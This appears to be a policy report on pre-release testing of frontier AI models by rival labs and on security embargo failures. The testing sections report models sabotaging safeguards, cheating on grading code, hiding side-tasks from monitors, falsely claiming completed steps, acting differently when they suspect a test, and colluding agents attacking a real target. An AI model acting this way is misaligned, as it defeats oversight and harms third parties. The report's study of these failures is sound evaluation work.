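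Results can depend heavily on how a tester sets up the experiment. In Anthropic's ordinary tests, Mythos Preview showed deceptive behaviour less than half as often as its predecessor. But outside testers also started it partway through a conversation in which it appeared to have already sabotaged its safeguards, and it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage. A reviewer with time for only one of these experiments could have reached a reassuring or a worrying conclusion, depending on which one they ran.

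Even the developer, which has far more time and knows the model best, can get elicitation wrong. Late in its testing of Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered mistakes that had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do. It was not confident that it had found them all.

Cheating makes the results even harder to interpret. METR tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle, but the estimate depended heavily on how METR detected and treated attempts to cheat. For example, a model might pass a test by finding the marking code and copying the expected answer. Counting that as a success makes the model look better at programming than it is, but counting it as a failure may hide an ability to do the task honestly. Someone has to read what the model did across many runs and decide how to score it.

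### Long tasks and trials with people

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that by February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier.

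Testing models on these longer tasks takes more preparation. To know that a task takes a person four weeks, a tester normally has to pay people to do it, which itself takes four weeks. The tester can do this before the review starts, but then has to guess months ahead how capable the next model will be. A test built from 12-hour tasks is of limited use on a model that can do week-long ones.

Trials with people are also slow, in their case because participants can't work through a long problem any faster to meet a release date. An AI agent can answer thousands of test questions overnight. But to find out whether a model helps someone plan a biological attack, Anthropic gave it to biology PhD graduates and had experts judge the feasibility of what they produced.

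Anthropic dealt with this by running its human trials on an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview. It then used automated tests to argue that the snapshot was about as capable as the finished model in the ways that mattered. This saves time at the end of development but adds the assumption that the trial results also apply to the finished model. An outside reviewer could do the same only if the developer provided a model well before the official review window opened.

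### A day of testing and the weeks of use that followed

Anthropic also tried a much shorter review of Mythos Preview before its own staff could use the model widely. Earlier models had gone into internal use as soon as their routine tests looked satisfactory. Because Mythos Preview had improved so much during training, Anthropic kept it out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team from alignment, interpretability and security tested it.

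The team ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. It replayed a week of requests that staff had made to earlier coding agents, checked whether the model was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and had security specialists tempt the model to steal its own weights. It also repeated an automated audit while suppressing the model's suspicion that it was being tested.

In the day's testing, the model refused to help steal its weights, even under pressure. But the testers found that it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side-tasks without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not. They found no sign of consistent harmful goals and recommended going ahead, and staff got access on 24 February.

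Anthropic found the most worrying behaviour only after that, when it monitored how the model behaved in internal use. It said the 24-hour check went wrong partly because the deadline led testers to focus on the most blatant failures. Its automated auditor also could not easily simulate the very long working sessions that concerned Anthropic most.

The third problem would affect any review before release. Anthropic wanted only a few people to use the model during the check, in case it was dangerous, but a few people can't give it work as varied as a whole company can. A longer review by the same small group would only partly help.

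Such behaviour can be very rare. In the monitoring figures, attempts to get round restrictions appeared in less than 0.01% of the model's responses, and clear dishonesty, such as earlier versions planting a flaw in a program and then reporting it as a discovery, in less than 0.0002%. If something happens with probability *p* in each response, a tester needs about 3/*p* responses for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That is 30,000 responses at the first rate and 1.5 million at the second, or more if the true rates are lower. The responses also have to come from realistic work, because a model may never show the behaviour when answering short, artificial questions.

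Anthropic still thought the check worthwhile and planned to repeat it with rehearsals on earlier snapshots. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a similar check, an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use.

### Long runs and many agents

In July 2026, models in two cybersecurity evaluations, one at OpenAI and one at UK AISI, acted against real targets outside the test. Both incidents happened in long, open-ended runs in which the models had tools and a lot of freedom in how to use them.

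The OpenAI case, the break-in at Hugging Face, involved many agents that were supposed to work in isolation. METR's investigation, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. A reviewer who tested one copy of the model at a time, however thoroughly, could hardly have observed this. Running a thousand agents together for days is expensive, and working out what they did takes longer than the run itself; METR's report came out the month after the incident.

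*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how UK AISI replayed its own incident to find the cause. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. A short test that only asked moral questions would have been falsely reassuring.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after the incidents, and its earlier tests had not led it to raise the estimate.

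### Models that suspect a test

Testing relies on a model behaving in much the same way when it isn't being tested. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos Preview and, in about 29% of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, found signs of unstated reasoning about whether the model was being tested.

Later models seem to act on such suspicions more often. By a different measure, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for not saying how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. The model might have behaved better because it thought someone was watching, or taken a harmful step because it thought the situation was fictional.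 Each would call for a different correction to the test results.

Anthropic isn't the only developer with this problem. Callahan reports in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway* that Apollo, METR and UK AISI all found evidence that GPT-5.6 reasoned about its safety tests and concealed some of its behaviour. The US government cleared the model on 26 June 2026, and it became public 13 days later. More generally, the International AI Safety Report for 2026 concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder, as cited by Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*.

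Reviewers can check whether a model is underperforming on purpose if they see more than its answers. METR reports in *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that it had an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR judge that the model was probably not doing this. The AI system also found many cases of cheating. METR also had OpenAI answer a checklist of questions about whether the evaluation results might be misleading.

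A rival testing the model through an ordinary API would not have its raw reasoning or the tools to examine its internals unless the developer provided them. If the model recognized the prompts as likely tests, the rival could collect answers for twelve weeks and still not know how far to trust them, so better access would help more than extra time.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR has also tried a very different kind of review. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they saw test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

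In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its work a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR could read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true value could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public statement was true of that figure, but it gave readers the impression of a much smaller speed-up. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

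METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

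METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an uncertain estimate. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Different analyses of the test scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other labs' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

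Still, nobody could have found the discrepancy by testing a model for two weeks, because it concerned how fast the company was moving and the evidence was in internal records. METR's test of Mythos 5.2 shows the difference, since it covered the same early snapshot of the model as the long assessment. With API access and some information from Anthropic, METR could compare the model with its predecessor and judge that it probably couldn't fully automate AI research. For a broader account of automated research at Anthropic, METR refers readers to the longer assessment.

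In May, METR had reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report with less data, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and loosely framed questions. An outsider can spot a weak argument by reading carefully, but METR needed the internal data to make a better estimate. METR has also done broader, quicker work. For example, its pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks.

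Company records can also reveal failures unrelated to the model's abilities. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed that one of its *classifiers*, the filters that block dangerous requests, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. The gap affected protection against known chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic revised an earlier risk estimate because of it. A reviewer testing each new model for two weeks might have missed the gap every time, particularly if the developer switched off its filters for the tests, as OpenAI and Anthropic partly did in 2025.

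Eleven weeks is longer than the usual gap between a leading lab's releases, so the lab would normally have replaced the model by the end of such a study. METR's work was better suited to judging a company over several models than to deciding whether to release one of them.

### Can AI agents do the testing faster?

Most of the testing periods above date from when people did more of the work themselves. AI agents can now do in days some jobs that used to take people months or years. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's latest model produced a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. If agents can do that, two weeks may now be plenty of time to examine a model.

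A few weeks may be enough for some kinds of testing. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on a standard AI chip, searching automatically for jailbreaks that work on any request. About 2,100 such chips could do that in two weeks. Anthropic used an older Claude model to read several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Mythos Preview, far more than its staff could have read. With similar help from a model, checking 1.5 million responses for a rare form of dishonesty looks feasible.

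These successes resemble the Fermat proof because a computer can check the results. It can verify a formal proof and can usually tell whether a jailbreak has worked, so agents can try a huge number of approaches and keep whatever succeeds. It is much harder to tell automatically whether a plan for a biological weapon would work, or whether a thousand agents are cooperating in a way that their developer would object to. OpenAI's marking program made mistakes even on the fairly simple tests of 2025.

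An automated auditor may also miss problems in a model from its own family, because the two may have learned the same habits. Rival labs could reduce this risk by supplying auditors built on different models, which would be a better reason for Musk's plan than the extra staff.

Agents can't eliminate all the waiting in a review. People in a trial need time to learn and work, and the developer needs time to fix the problems reviewers find. Unexpected behaviour in ordinary use can't be observed until people start using the model. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 more intensively than any earlier release, but still continued its automated search for jailbreaks after the model was public.

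Developers and attackers have the same AI agents as reviewers. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If AI doubles both the speed of testing and the rate at which new abilities appear, reviewers are no further ahead. People looking for harmful uses after release can also automate their search, and they don't have to stop after two weeks.

For tests that a computer can mark, agents probably make a two-week window about as useful as a month or more used to be. They help much less with everything else, including most of what surprised the developers in 2026.

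### What 2, 4 and 12 weeks could show

The second column of the table gives documented results. The other columns are judgements about what a skilled team could plausibly show, assuming it has its tests ready on the first day, plenty of computing power and access to the model's reasoning. No study has compared the three lengths of testing on the same model.

| Risk | Evidence so far | 2 weeks (judgement) | 4 weeks (judgement) | 12 weeks (judgement) |
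|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Mythos completed a 32-step simulated attack | Whether the model passes existing exercises | Performance with better tools and on new exercises | How well it finds unknown flaws across many real systems |
| Help with biological weapons | SecureBio tested two checkpoints in 8 days; Anthropic ran slower human trials on an earlier snapshot | Scores on knowledge and planning tests | Experts' judgement of its help on longer problems | Results of a modest trial with people |
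| Automation of AI research | A test by API measured a model's skills; an 11-week study found a company moving about twice as fast | Skill on tasks with checkable answers | Skill on some longer tasks, plus staff interviews | A rough estimate of the company's pace, if it opens its records |
| Rare harmful conduct by one agent | A 24-hour check missed the most worrying behaviour | Blatant or fairly common failures | Some rarer failures, from replayed work | Failures in real use, if staff use the model under monitoring |
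| Harmful conduct by many agents | About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated in one evaluation | Very little beyond a first trial run | A few large runs, partly analysed | Repeated runs, with time to investigate causes |
| Different behaviour under test | Suspicion of a test shaped choices in 43% of one model's audit transcripts | How often the model suspects a test | Some effects of suppressing that suspicion | A comparison with monitored use, though still no proof |
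| Faulty misuse filters | One gap lasted 11 months; OpenAI spent 700,000 chip-hours looking for jailbreaks | Many jailbreaks, from automated search | Whether the first repairs work | Gaps in coverage, if reviewers can inspect the company's logs |

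## How often do security embargoes fail, and how?

A lab that lent its rivals an unreleased model would rely on them to keep quiet, much as vendors rely on each other during an embargo. Most software embargoes last as long as planned. Of the 139 that Linux distributors held between January and October 2026, five ended early. The best-known failures had different causes, and only some involved anyone passing on the secret.

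### How the secrets got out

| Case | Planned secrecy | Who knew | What got out early | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaminsky's DNS flaw, 2008 | 29 days after the patch; lasted 13 | Makers of DNS software and a few researchers | The whole attack | Public exploits within days |
| The vendor-sec mailing list, 2011 | Varied, since the list handled many flaws | Linux and BSD developers | Probably the list's email, for about five weeks | Unknown |
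| KRACK, 2017 | Until 16 October | Wi-Fi and operating-system vendors | One vendor's patch, 47 days early | None known |
| Meltdown and Spectre, 2018 | 222 days; lasted 216 | Chip makers, operating-system developers, large cloud companies | The general nature of the flaws | Some vendors had no patch ready |
| SharePoint, 2025 | Until the patch of 8 July | Microsoft and possibly its security partners | Possibly technical details | Break-ins at dozens of agencies and companies |
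| Dirty Frag, 2026 | 5 days; lasted 4 hours | Linux developers and distributors | A working exploit for one of two flaws | Distributors had no patch ready |

In 2008 outsiders worked out an embargoed flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS) from a few clues. DNS turns a web address into the number of the computer that holds the site. A DNS server that doesn't have a number stored queries another server and accepts the first reply with the right code, one of 65,536 possibilities. An attacker could always send forged replies and hope to guess the code, but once a genuine reply arrived, the server stored it for hours and stopped querying, so the attacker got few chances. The researcher Dan Kaminsky found that requesting made-up names within the same domain gave the attacker a new chance each time, and that one successful forgery could redirect the whole domain.

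The makers of DNS software worked on a patch in secret from March and released it together on 8 July. The patch made each server send its queries from randomly chosen ports, which an attacker would also have to guess. Kaminsky planned to explain the attack at a conference on 6 August, and asked other researchers not to speculate publicly before then. But the patch suggested that the attack involved forged replies, and on 21 July the researcher Thomas Dullien published a guess that was nearly right. Matasano, a security firm that already knew the details, then posted a full explanation. It soon took the post down, but others had copied it. The details had stayed secret for more than three months while the patch was being prepared, but for less than half of the 29 days between its release and the talk.

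Meltdown and Spectre also became public early because of a patch. Processors save time by starting instructions before checking whether a program is allowed to run them, and these flaws let a program read protected memory from the traces this leaves. To stop Meltdown, Linux developers had to separate the system's memory from that of ordinary programs, which slowed computers down. The developers work in public, so although they could hide the reason for the change, outsiders saw how quickly they accepted it despite the slowdown. In December 2017 an engineer at the chip maker AMD added a public note explaining why AMD's processors did not need the change, which indicated the cause. Press reports followed, and Google and the chip makers disclosed the flaws on 3 January 2018, six days earlier than planned.

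KRACK, a flaw in Wi-Fi encryption, is the usual example of a vendor releasing a patch before an embargo ends. An attacker who repeats one message in the exchange that sets up a connection can make a device reuse an encryption key, which may reveal the data the device sends. Mathy Vanhoef, who found the flaw, told the developers of the operating system OpenBSD in July 2017 and sent them a suggested patch. Their leader, Theo de Raadt, objected to holding a finished patch for weeks, so Vanhoef let them release it quietly. They released it on 30 August, while other vendors waited until 16 October. OpenBSD broke no agreement, but anyone who read its patch in those 47 days could have found the flaw. Vanhoef later regretted giving permission and decided to notify OpenBSD closer to the end of future embargoes.

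### A break-in and a suspected leak

Linux distributors once shared details of embargoed vulnerabilities through a private mailing list called vendor-sec. On 3 March 2011 its moderator, Meissner, announced that somebody had broken into the server. *Vendor-sec host compromised, shut down* (Meissner, 2011) reports that the intruder had probably been reading the list's email since 20 January, possibly longer. Meissner had removed the intruder's backdoor but did not know how the break-in had happened, and advised members to stop sending embargoed information to the list.

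The intruder apparently read that announcement. About five hours later, they returned to the server and destroyed the installation (Edge, 2011). Nobody has established which flaws they learned about or whether they used them. Because every message went through one machine, one break-in exposed the secrets of every vendor on the list, even those with excellent security of their own.

In the SharePoint case, security companies in the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) were suspected of leaking. Since 2008, the program has given its members early details of flaws in Microsoft products so that they can prepare protection for their customers. Microsoft removed a Chinese member in 2012 for leaking details of a flaw, according to TMCnet's *Microsoft Probes Potential MAPP Leak Following SharePoint Breaches*.

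According to Microsoft's analysis, Chinese hackers were attacking SharePoint, its software for sharing documents within organisations, by 7 July 2025, a day before the patch came out. They then found a way round the patch, and Microsoft had to issue a stronger one, ProPublica reports. Dozens of government agencies and companies were hacked, according to FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025).

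Microsoft investigated whether someone in MAPP had tipped off the attackers. It has not published proof that anyone did. The attackers may instead have found the flaws themselves, and after 8 July they could have studied the patch. Microsoft still restricted the programme in July for companies in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to their governments, which would include China (Bloomberg, *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws*, 2025). Those companies now get a general written description but no sample exploit code (Paganini, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, 2025).

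A company under such a law may have to break either the law or the embargo, however trustworthy its staff are. Musk's plan includes Chinese labs, so it could create the same conflict. Withholding exploit code also protects less now that AI models can write exploits.

### Four hours of Dirty Frag

The most recent case in the table may combine several of these routes. Hyunwoo Kim reported two Linux flaws, together called Dirty Frag, to the system's developers on 29 and 30 April 2026, and sent patches to the Linux networking developers' mailing list. Together the flaws let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. On 7 May Kim told the distributors privately and proposed a five-day embargo. An "unrelated third party" published an exploit for one of the flaws the same day, so Kim published everything with the distributors' agreement, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026).

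The Record reports that nobody has identified the third party. The patches had been on the mailing list for about a week, and the third party may have realised what they fixed or found the flaw independently. A distributor could also have leaked the flaw within those four hours, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that.

Linux developers customarily post security fixes in public without mentioning security, and other projects sometimes do the same. Openwall, the project that runs the distributors' private lists, counted 79 embargoes in its 2025 figures. In at least eight of them, a fix or report had appeared elsewhere before the distributors received the private warning. One fix, for the data-transfer tool curl, had been public for 47 days. In these cases the embargo hides only the fix's security significance, which Project Zero now assumes attackers can work out almost at once.

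Openwall's rules generally treat a flaw as public once its fix is in a public repository, with exceptions for some Linux flaws and for less serious flaws in curl.

### How often the Linux embargoes fail

Openwall's two security contact lists began after vendor-sec closed. Twenty distributors, including Red Hat, Amazon and Microsoft's Linux group, belong to one list, and the other includes them plus four makers of related systems. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* limits embargoes to 14 days. It also bars members from sharing embargoed details with the rest of their company or hinting at them by shipping an unexplained fix. A member that causes a leak must report it urgently and investigate. The server encrypts each message separately for every recipient.

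For each embargo, Openwall publishes the date the list received the report, the planned disclosure date and the date the flaw became public. These records include the embargoes that held, which collections of anecdotes leave out.

| | 2025 | January–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embargoes | 79 | 139 |
| Average length | 6.95 days | 8.62 days |
| Clearly ended before the planned date | 1 (1.3%) | 5 (3.6%) |
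| Early endings per 1,000 days of embargo | 1.8 | 4.2 |

Besides Dirty Frag, the 2026 failures in Openwall (2026) include a Linux flaw that stayed secret for just over three hours instead of nearly six days. Members dropped the embargo on a flaw in uutils, a set of basic tools, after a day because the flaw was already public. An embargo on compromised website certificates from the company eMudhra lasted 20 hours instead of the planned 14 days. The last one, on flaws in PHP, ended only a day early. The figures don't include a cause for every change of date, so some of these failures may not have been leaks.

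The apparent rise from 2025 may be due to chance. If the true failure rate were the same in both years, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in ten. The average embargo length in 2026 is too high because it includes reports that members forgot or left unresolved. The longest "embargo" lasted nearly 58 days and ended with a public message dismissing the report as "AI slop". Without such cases, the failure rate per day would be somewhat higher.

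Distributors also usually join after the developers have written a fix, so Openwall's figures cover only the last week or so of secrecy. In the Dirty Frag case, they include only four hours and omit the preceding week. Nobody publishes comparable figures for the much longer period of secrecy when a flaw takes three months to repair.

The lists have kept their embargoes short even as the workload has grown. Fiskerstrand counted 24 reports from June to October 2017, and they became public after an average of 5.84 days. Members now handle almost three times as many reports a month as they did then.

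Famous cases such as Kaminsky's flaw, KRACK and Meltdown make large embargoes seem to fail more often than they do, because an embargo that works ends in an ordinary security notice that few people remember. Official counts, however, probably understate failures, because some leaks go undetected. The vendor-sec intruder read the list's email for about five weeks before anyone noticed, and might have continued for years with a little more care. A thief who wants to use a flaw also benefits from letting the embargo run until its planned date. If members notice only half of all leaks, a measured rate of 3.6% means a true rate of about 7%.

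### A simple model of a shared secret

The chance of keeping a secret falls as more parties learn it and as they hold it for longer. Suppose each party has the same small chance, *h*, of losing the secret on any day, and that the parties fail independently. For *n* parties over *T* days, the chance that nobody loses it has the same form as the chance that *n* equally skilled testers all miss a capability:

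exp(−hnT)

The next table uses *h* = 0.0002, or one loss in 5,000 days for each party. This value is invented, because nobody has measured it.

| Parties | Secret survives 14 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 97% | 91% |
| 20 | 95% | 89% | 70% |
| 100 | 76% | 55% | 17% |

A small group could apparently keep a secret for three months, while a hundred companies would probably fail. Six labs reviewing a rival's model for two weeks would keep the secret 98% of the time. But a rival lab could gain a good deal by quietly using what it had learned, whereas a Linux distributor gains almost nothing from a leak.

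The 2026 Linux figures seem to support the invented number. They give 0.0042 failures a day, which comes to about 0.0002 when divided among 20 distributors. But the division makes sense only if the distributors caused the failures, and for Dirty Frag the published accounts point to an outsider. Adding a daily chance *u* that the secret gets out in some way that doesn't depend on the number of parties gives

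exp(−(hn + u)T)

If distributors caused all the 2026 failures, a group of 100 would keep a secret for 90 days only 15% of the time, and a group of five 91% of the time. If outsiders caused them all, the figure would be 69% for both groups. The benefit of cutting the membership from 100 to five therefore depends on what caused past failures, which matters more than how many there were.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. At vendor-sec, one weak server endangered every member, however many there were and however careful each was. Shared habits can have a similar effect. Suppose half of all 100-member groups are so careful that they never leak, and members of the other half leak at twice the invented rate. The average rate is unchanged, but 51% of the groups now keep a secret for 90 days instead of 17%, and the failures recur in the same groups.

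The risk also changes during an embargo. The Meltdown embargo lasted seven months and then collapsed within weeks of the patches becoming visible. A few vendors knew Vanhoef's secret in July, and many knew by the end of August. The formula would be more accurate if it added up the risk day by day, with more parties and more visible clues towards the end. An organiser can therefore reduce the risk easily by telling most participants late, as Openwall's lists do.

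### When somebody else finds it

An embargo can also fail without a leak or a clue, when an outsider independently rediscovers the flaw. In the RAND study of privately held exploits, Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders found and published about 5.7% of the flaws in a year, a figure that Lbath and colleagues still cite in their 2026 review. Herr, Schneier and Morris estimated a much higher rediscovery rate in *Taking Stock* (2017), at 15% to 20% within a year.

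The two estimates may both be right, because they describe different flaws. RAND's came from one group's private collection, which presumably favoured flaws that others would struggle to find. RAND also could not count anyone who found a flaw and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues used reports of flaws in browsers, phones and other popular software, where many people were looking for the same things. At a steady rate, RAND's 5.7% a year means about a 1.4% chance of rediscovery during a 90-day embargo, and Herr and colleagues' 15% to 20% means 4% to 5%, so either estimate made a three-month embargo look fairly safe.

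By April 2026, independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaws while those flaws were still under embargo, according to Clemens Lang. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, replied that different groups were sending duplicate reports "within just a few days", the time it takes to accept a fix (2026, in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many people were running the same tools on the same code. Linux developers now require people to report AI-found bugs publicly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*.

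These accounts don't give a rate. Calculating one would require counting the flaws that drew a single report as well as those that drew several. Linux is also among the most closely examined software in the world, and far fewer searchers may be looking for flaws in an obscure hospital program like ScanView. But the number of searchers is growing fast. Lbath and colleagues found 268 vulnerability records for 2025 that named an AI system as a finder, and 2,290 for the first ten months of 2026.

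*HoF-Bench* (2026), a controlled test, gives some idea of how easily a second model finds the flaws a first one found. It gave models weaker than the leading ones the files containing flaws that AI had already discovered, and an automated judge checked whether each report identified the right flaw. Running a model four times instead of once found roughly 12 to 20 more flaws. Splitting the same number of runs among different models found even more, because the models missed different flaws.

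The models in that test were told which files to read, whereas an attacker normally has to search the whole program. But a vendor's notice, an unusual patch or a rumour can narrow the search to a few files. Kaminsky's rivals took nearly two weeks to use a similar hint, while someone with several AI models could try thousands of guesses in an afternoon.

Even a well-kept embargo can fail through rediscovery, when someone outside it finds the same flaw independently. If outsiders found 10% of the remaining secret flaws each week (an invented rate), a flaw would have an 81% chance of staying secret for 14 days and a 26% chance of staying secret for 90 days, even if no insider leaked it. Not every rediscovery does harm, since the second finder may be another honest researcher.

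Torvalds's solution has the usual drawback of full disclosure, which is that distributors can't prepare a patch before the flaw becomes public. Even a five-day embargo lets them do that. Distributors evidently still find embargoes useful, since they held more in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025. It seems sensible to keep embargoes that vendors can finish within days and to stop expecting much from those that last for months, although some problems unfortunately take that long to fix.

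### The weaknesses nobody will name

In early December 2026, two AI companies were keeping such a secret. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to resist quantum computers). It said AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use. In a joint statement with two other agencies, it said the discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*.

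Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that British and Australian agencies also urged a faster move. So did eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, one cryptographer told Paoletto (2026) that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

In their own statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to reveal and when. They did not name the affected methods, describe how they had found the weaknesses or give the exact dates.

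By then the public already had several clues. The NSA had told operators to find and remove a list of encryption methods, some of them widely used to secure websites. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, confirmed that the company had been briefed, and his advice to the public covered "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography", two common families of encryption. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects this and other reactions. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, the version of RSA used in online finance, so Prince's advice may have been deliberately broad.

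A researcher who wants to repeat the discovery therefore knows that it exists, that AI models can make it, and roughly where to look. Kaminsky's secret lasted 13 days after a comparable announcement. This one may last longer, because Kaminsky's patch revealed how his attack worked, whereas a move to different mathematics does not reveal this one. But two labs have already found such weaknesses independently, which is rediscovery or close to it. Both also pointed out that research is not limited to American labs.

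The agencies could hardly have avoided giving clues, because attackers can learn something from any reason strong enough to persuade operators to replace encryption years ahead of schedule. Silence is also risky, because the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can decrypt them. Replacing the encryption later does not protect messages already copied.

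The main difficulty is the time required. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and many organisations will be slower. If 20 organisations knew the details, the chance of keeping them secret until the end of June would be 44% at the invented rate used above, before counting rediscovery. The number of organisations that actually know is not public.

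The labs have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models, and are adding safeguards meant to stop those models from helping anyone develop new attacks. Withholding the method is probably right while so many systems depend on the affected encryption. But the labs have not set a date for publishing the details, so a bank deciding how quickly to act has no deadline to plan around. It knows only that there is an official warning and that someone else may already be looking for the method.

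Both labs found these weaknesses during the kind of testing that a pre-release review would involve. An outside reviewer who tested the models thoroughly enough could have found the weaknesses too, and would then have had to keep them secret.

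## What could leak when one AI lab tests another's model?

A software embargo protects one secret, the details of a flaw, and nearly everyone who knows it wants a patch released before the flaw becomes public. A lab that lets a rival test an unreleased model risks exposing several secrets, and the rival could profit from some of them.

| What could leak | Who gains | How soon harm follows | Whether anyone can undo it |
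|---|---|---|---|
| The model's existence and release date | Rivals and investors | Days | No, but the news loses its value at release |
| Its scores, and the methods behind it | Rivals | Weeks or months | No, though methods go out of date |
| Its outputs | Labs that train cheaper models on them | Weeks | Rarely, since the copying lab keeps what its model has learned |
| Its weights | Anyone with enough computers to run it | Hours or days | No |
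| The review's findings | Rivals, and attackers if the finding is usable | Immediately, for a working attack | Sometimes, by repairing the filter or the software under attack |

Leaked news, scores and outputs mostly harm the developer. Stolen weights or an exploitable finding harm the public, much as a leaked software flaw does. Developers have commercial reasons to guard against all these leaks, and some of their precautions make the testing worse.

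### News, scores and methods

The public learned of Claude Mythos before Anthropic was ready, when Fortune reported in March 2026 that the company had left draft material about the model where outsiders could read it. The early news did no obvious damage, and Anthropic gave the model to its security partners the following month. A rival with two weeks' notice of a new model might make more use of the news, for instance by bringing forward its own launch. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) notes that the labs are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market flotations, so a reviewer who has seen a disappointing score also has information that investors could trade on.

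A rival that only sends a model questions learns little about how the developer built it, but reviewers who work inside the company learn much more. According to METR, Anthropic described its cuts to METR's study of AI research as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Members of the public who think AI is already moving too fast also have some reason to want such information removed. But the cuts also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more.

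The reviewing lab's private tests could leak too. A developer that sees a test can train its next model to pass it, deliberately or by accidentally including the questions in the training data. The score then goes up whether or not the model is safer, so every later review that uses the test is less informative.

### Outputs that train a rival's model

In *distillation*, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many questions, collects the answers and adjusts the student until it gives similar ones. The student may pick up much of the teacher's skill for far less than the teacher cost to develop.

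How much the student learns from each question depends on what the teacher reveals. A language model works by giving every possible next word a probability. Suppose a teacher continues "The patient has a" with *fever* 60% of the time, *cough* 30% and *rash* 10%. If the student's developer can see these probabilities, it adjusts the student to make

−Σ p(w) × log q(w)

as small as possible, where p(w) is the teacher's probability for the word *w* and q(w) is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. A developer that sees only the finished text gets one word at a time, and would need about 900 answers to estimate the 10% for *rash* to within roughly one percentage point.

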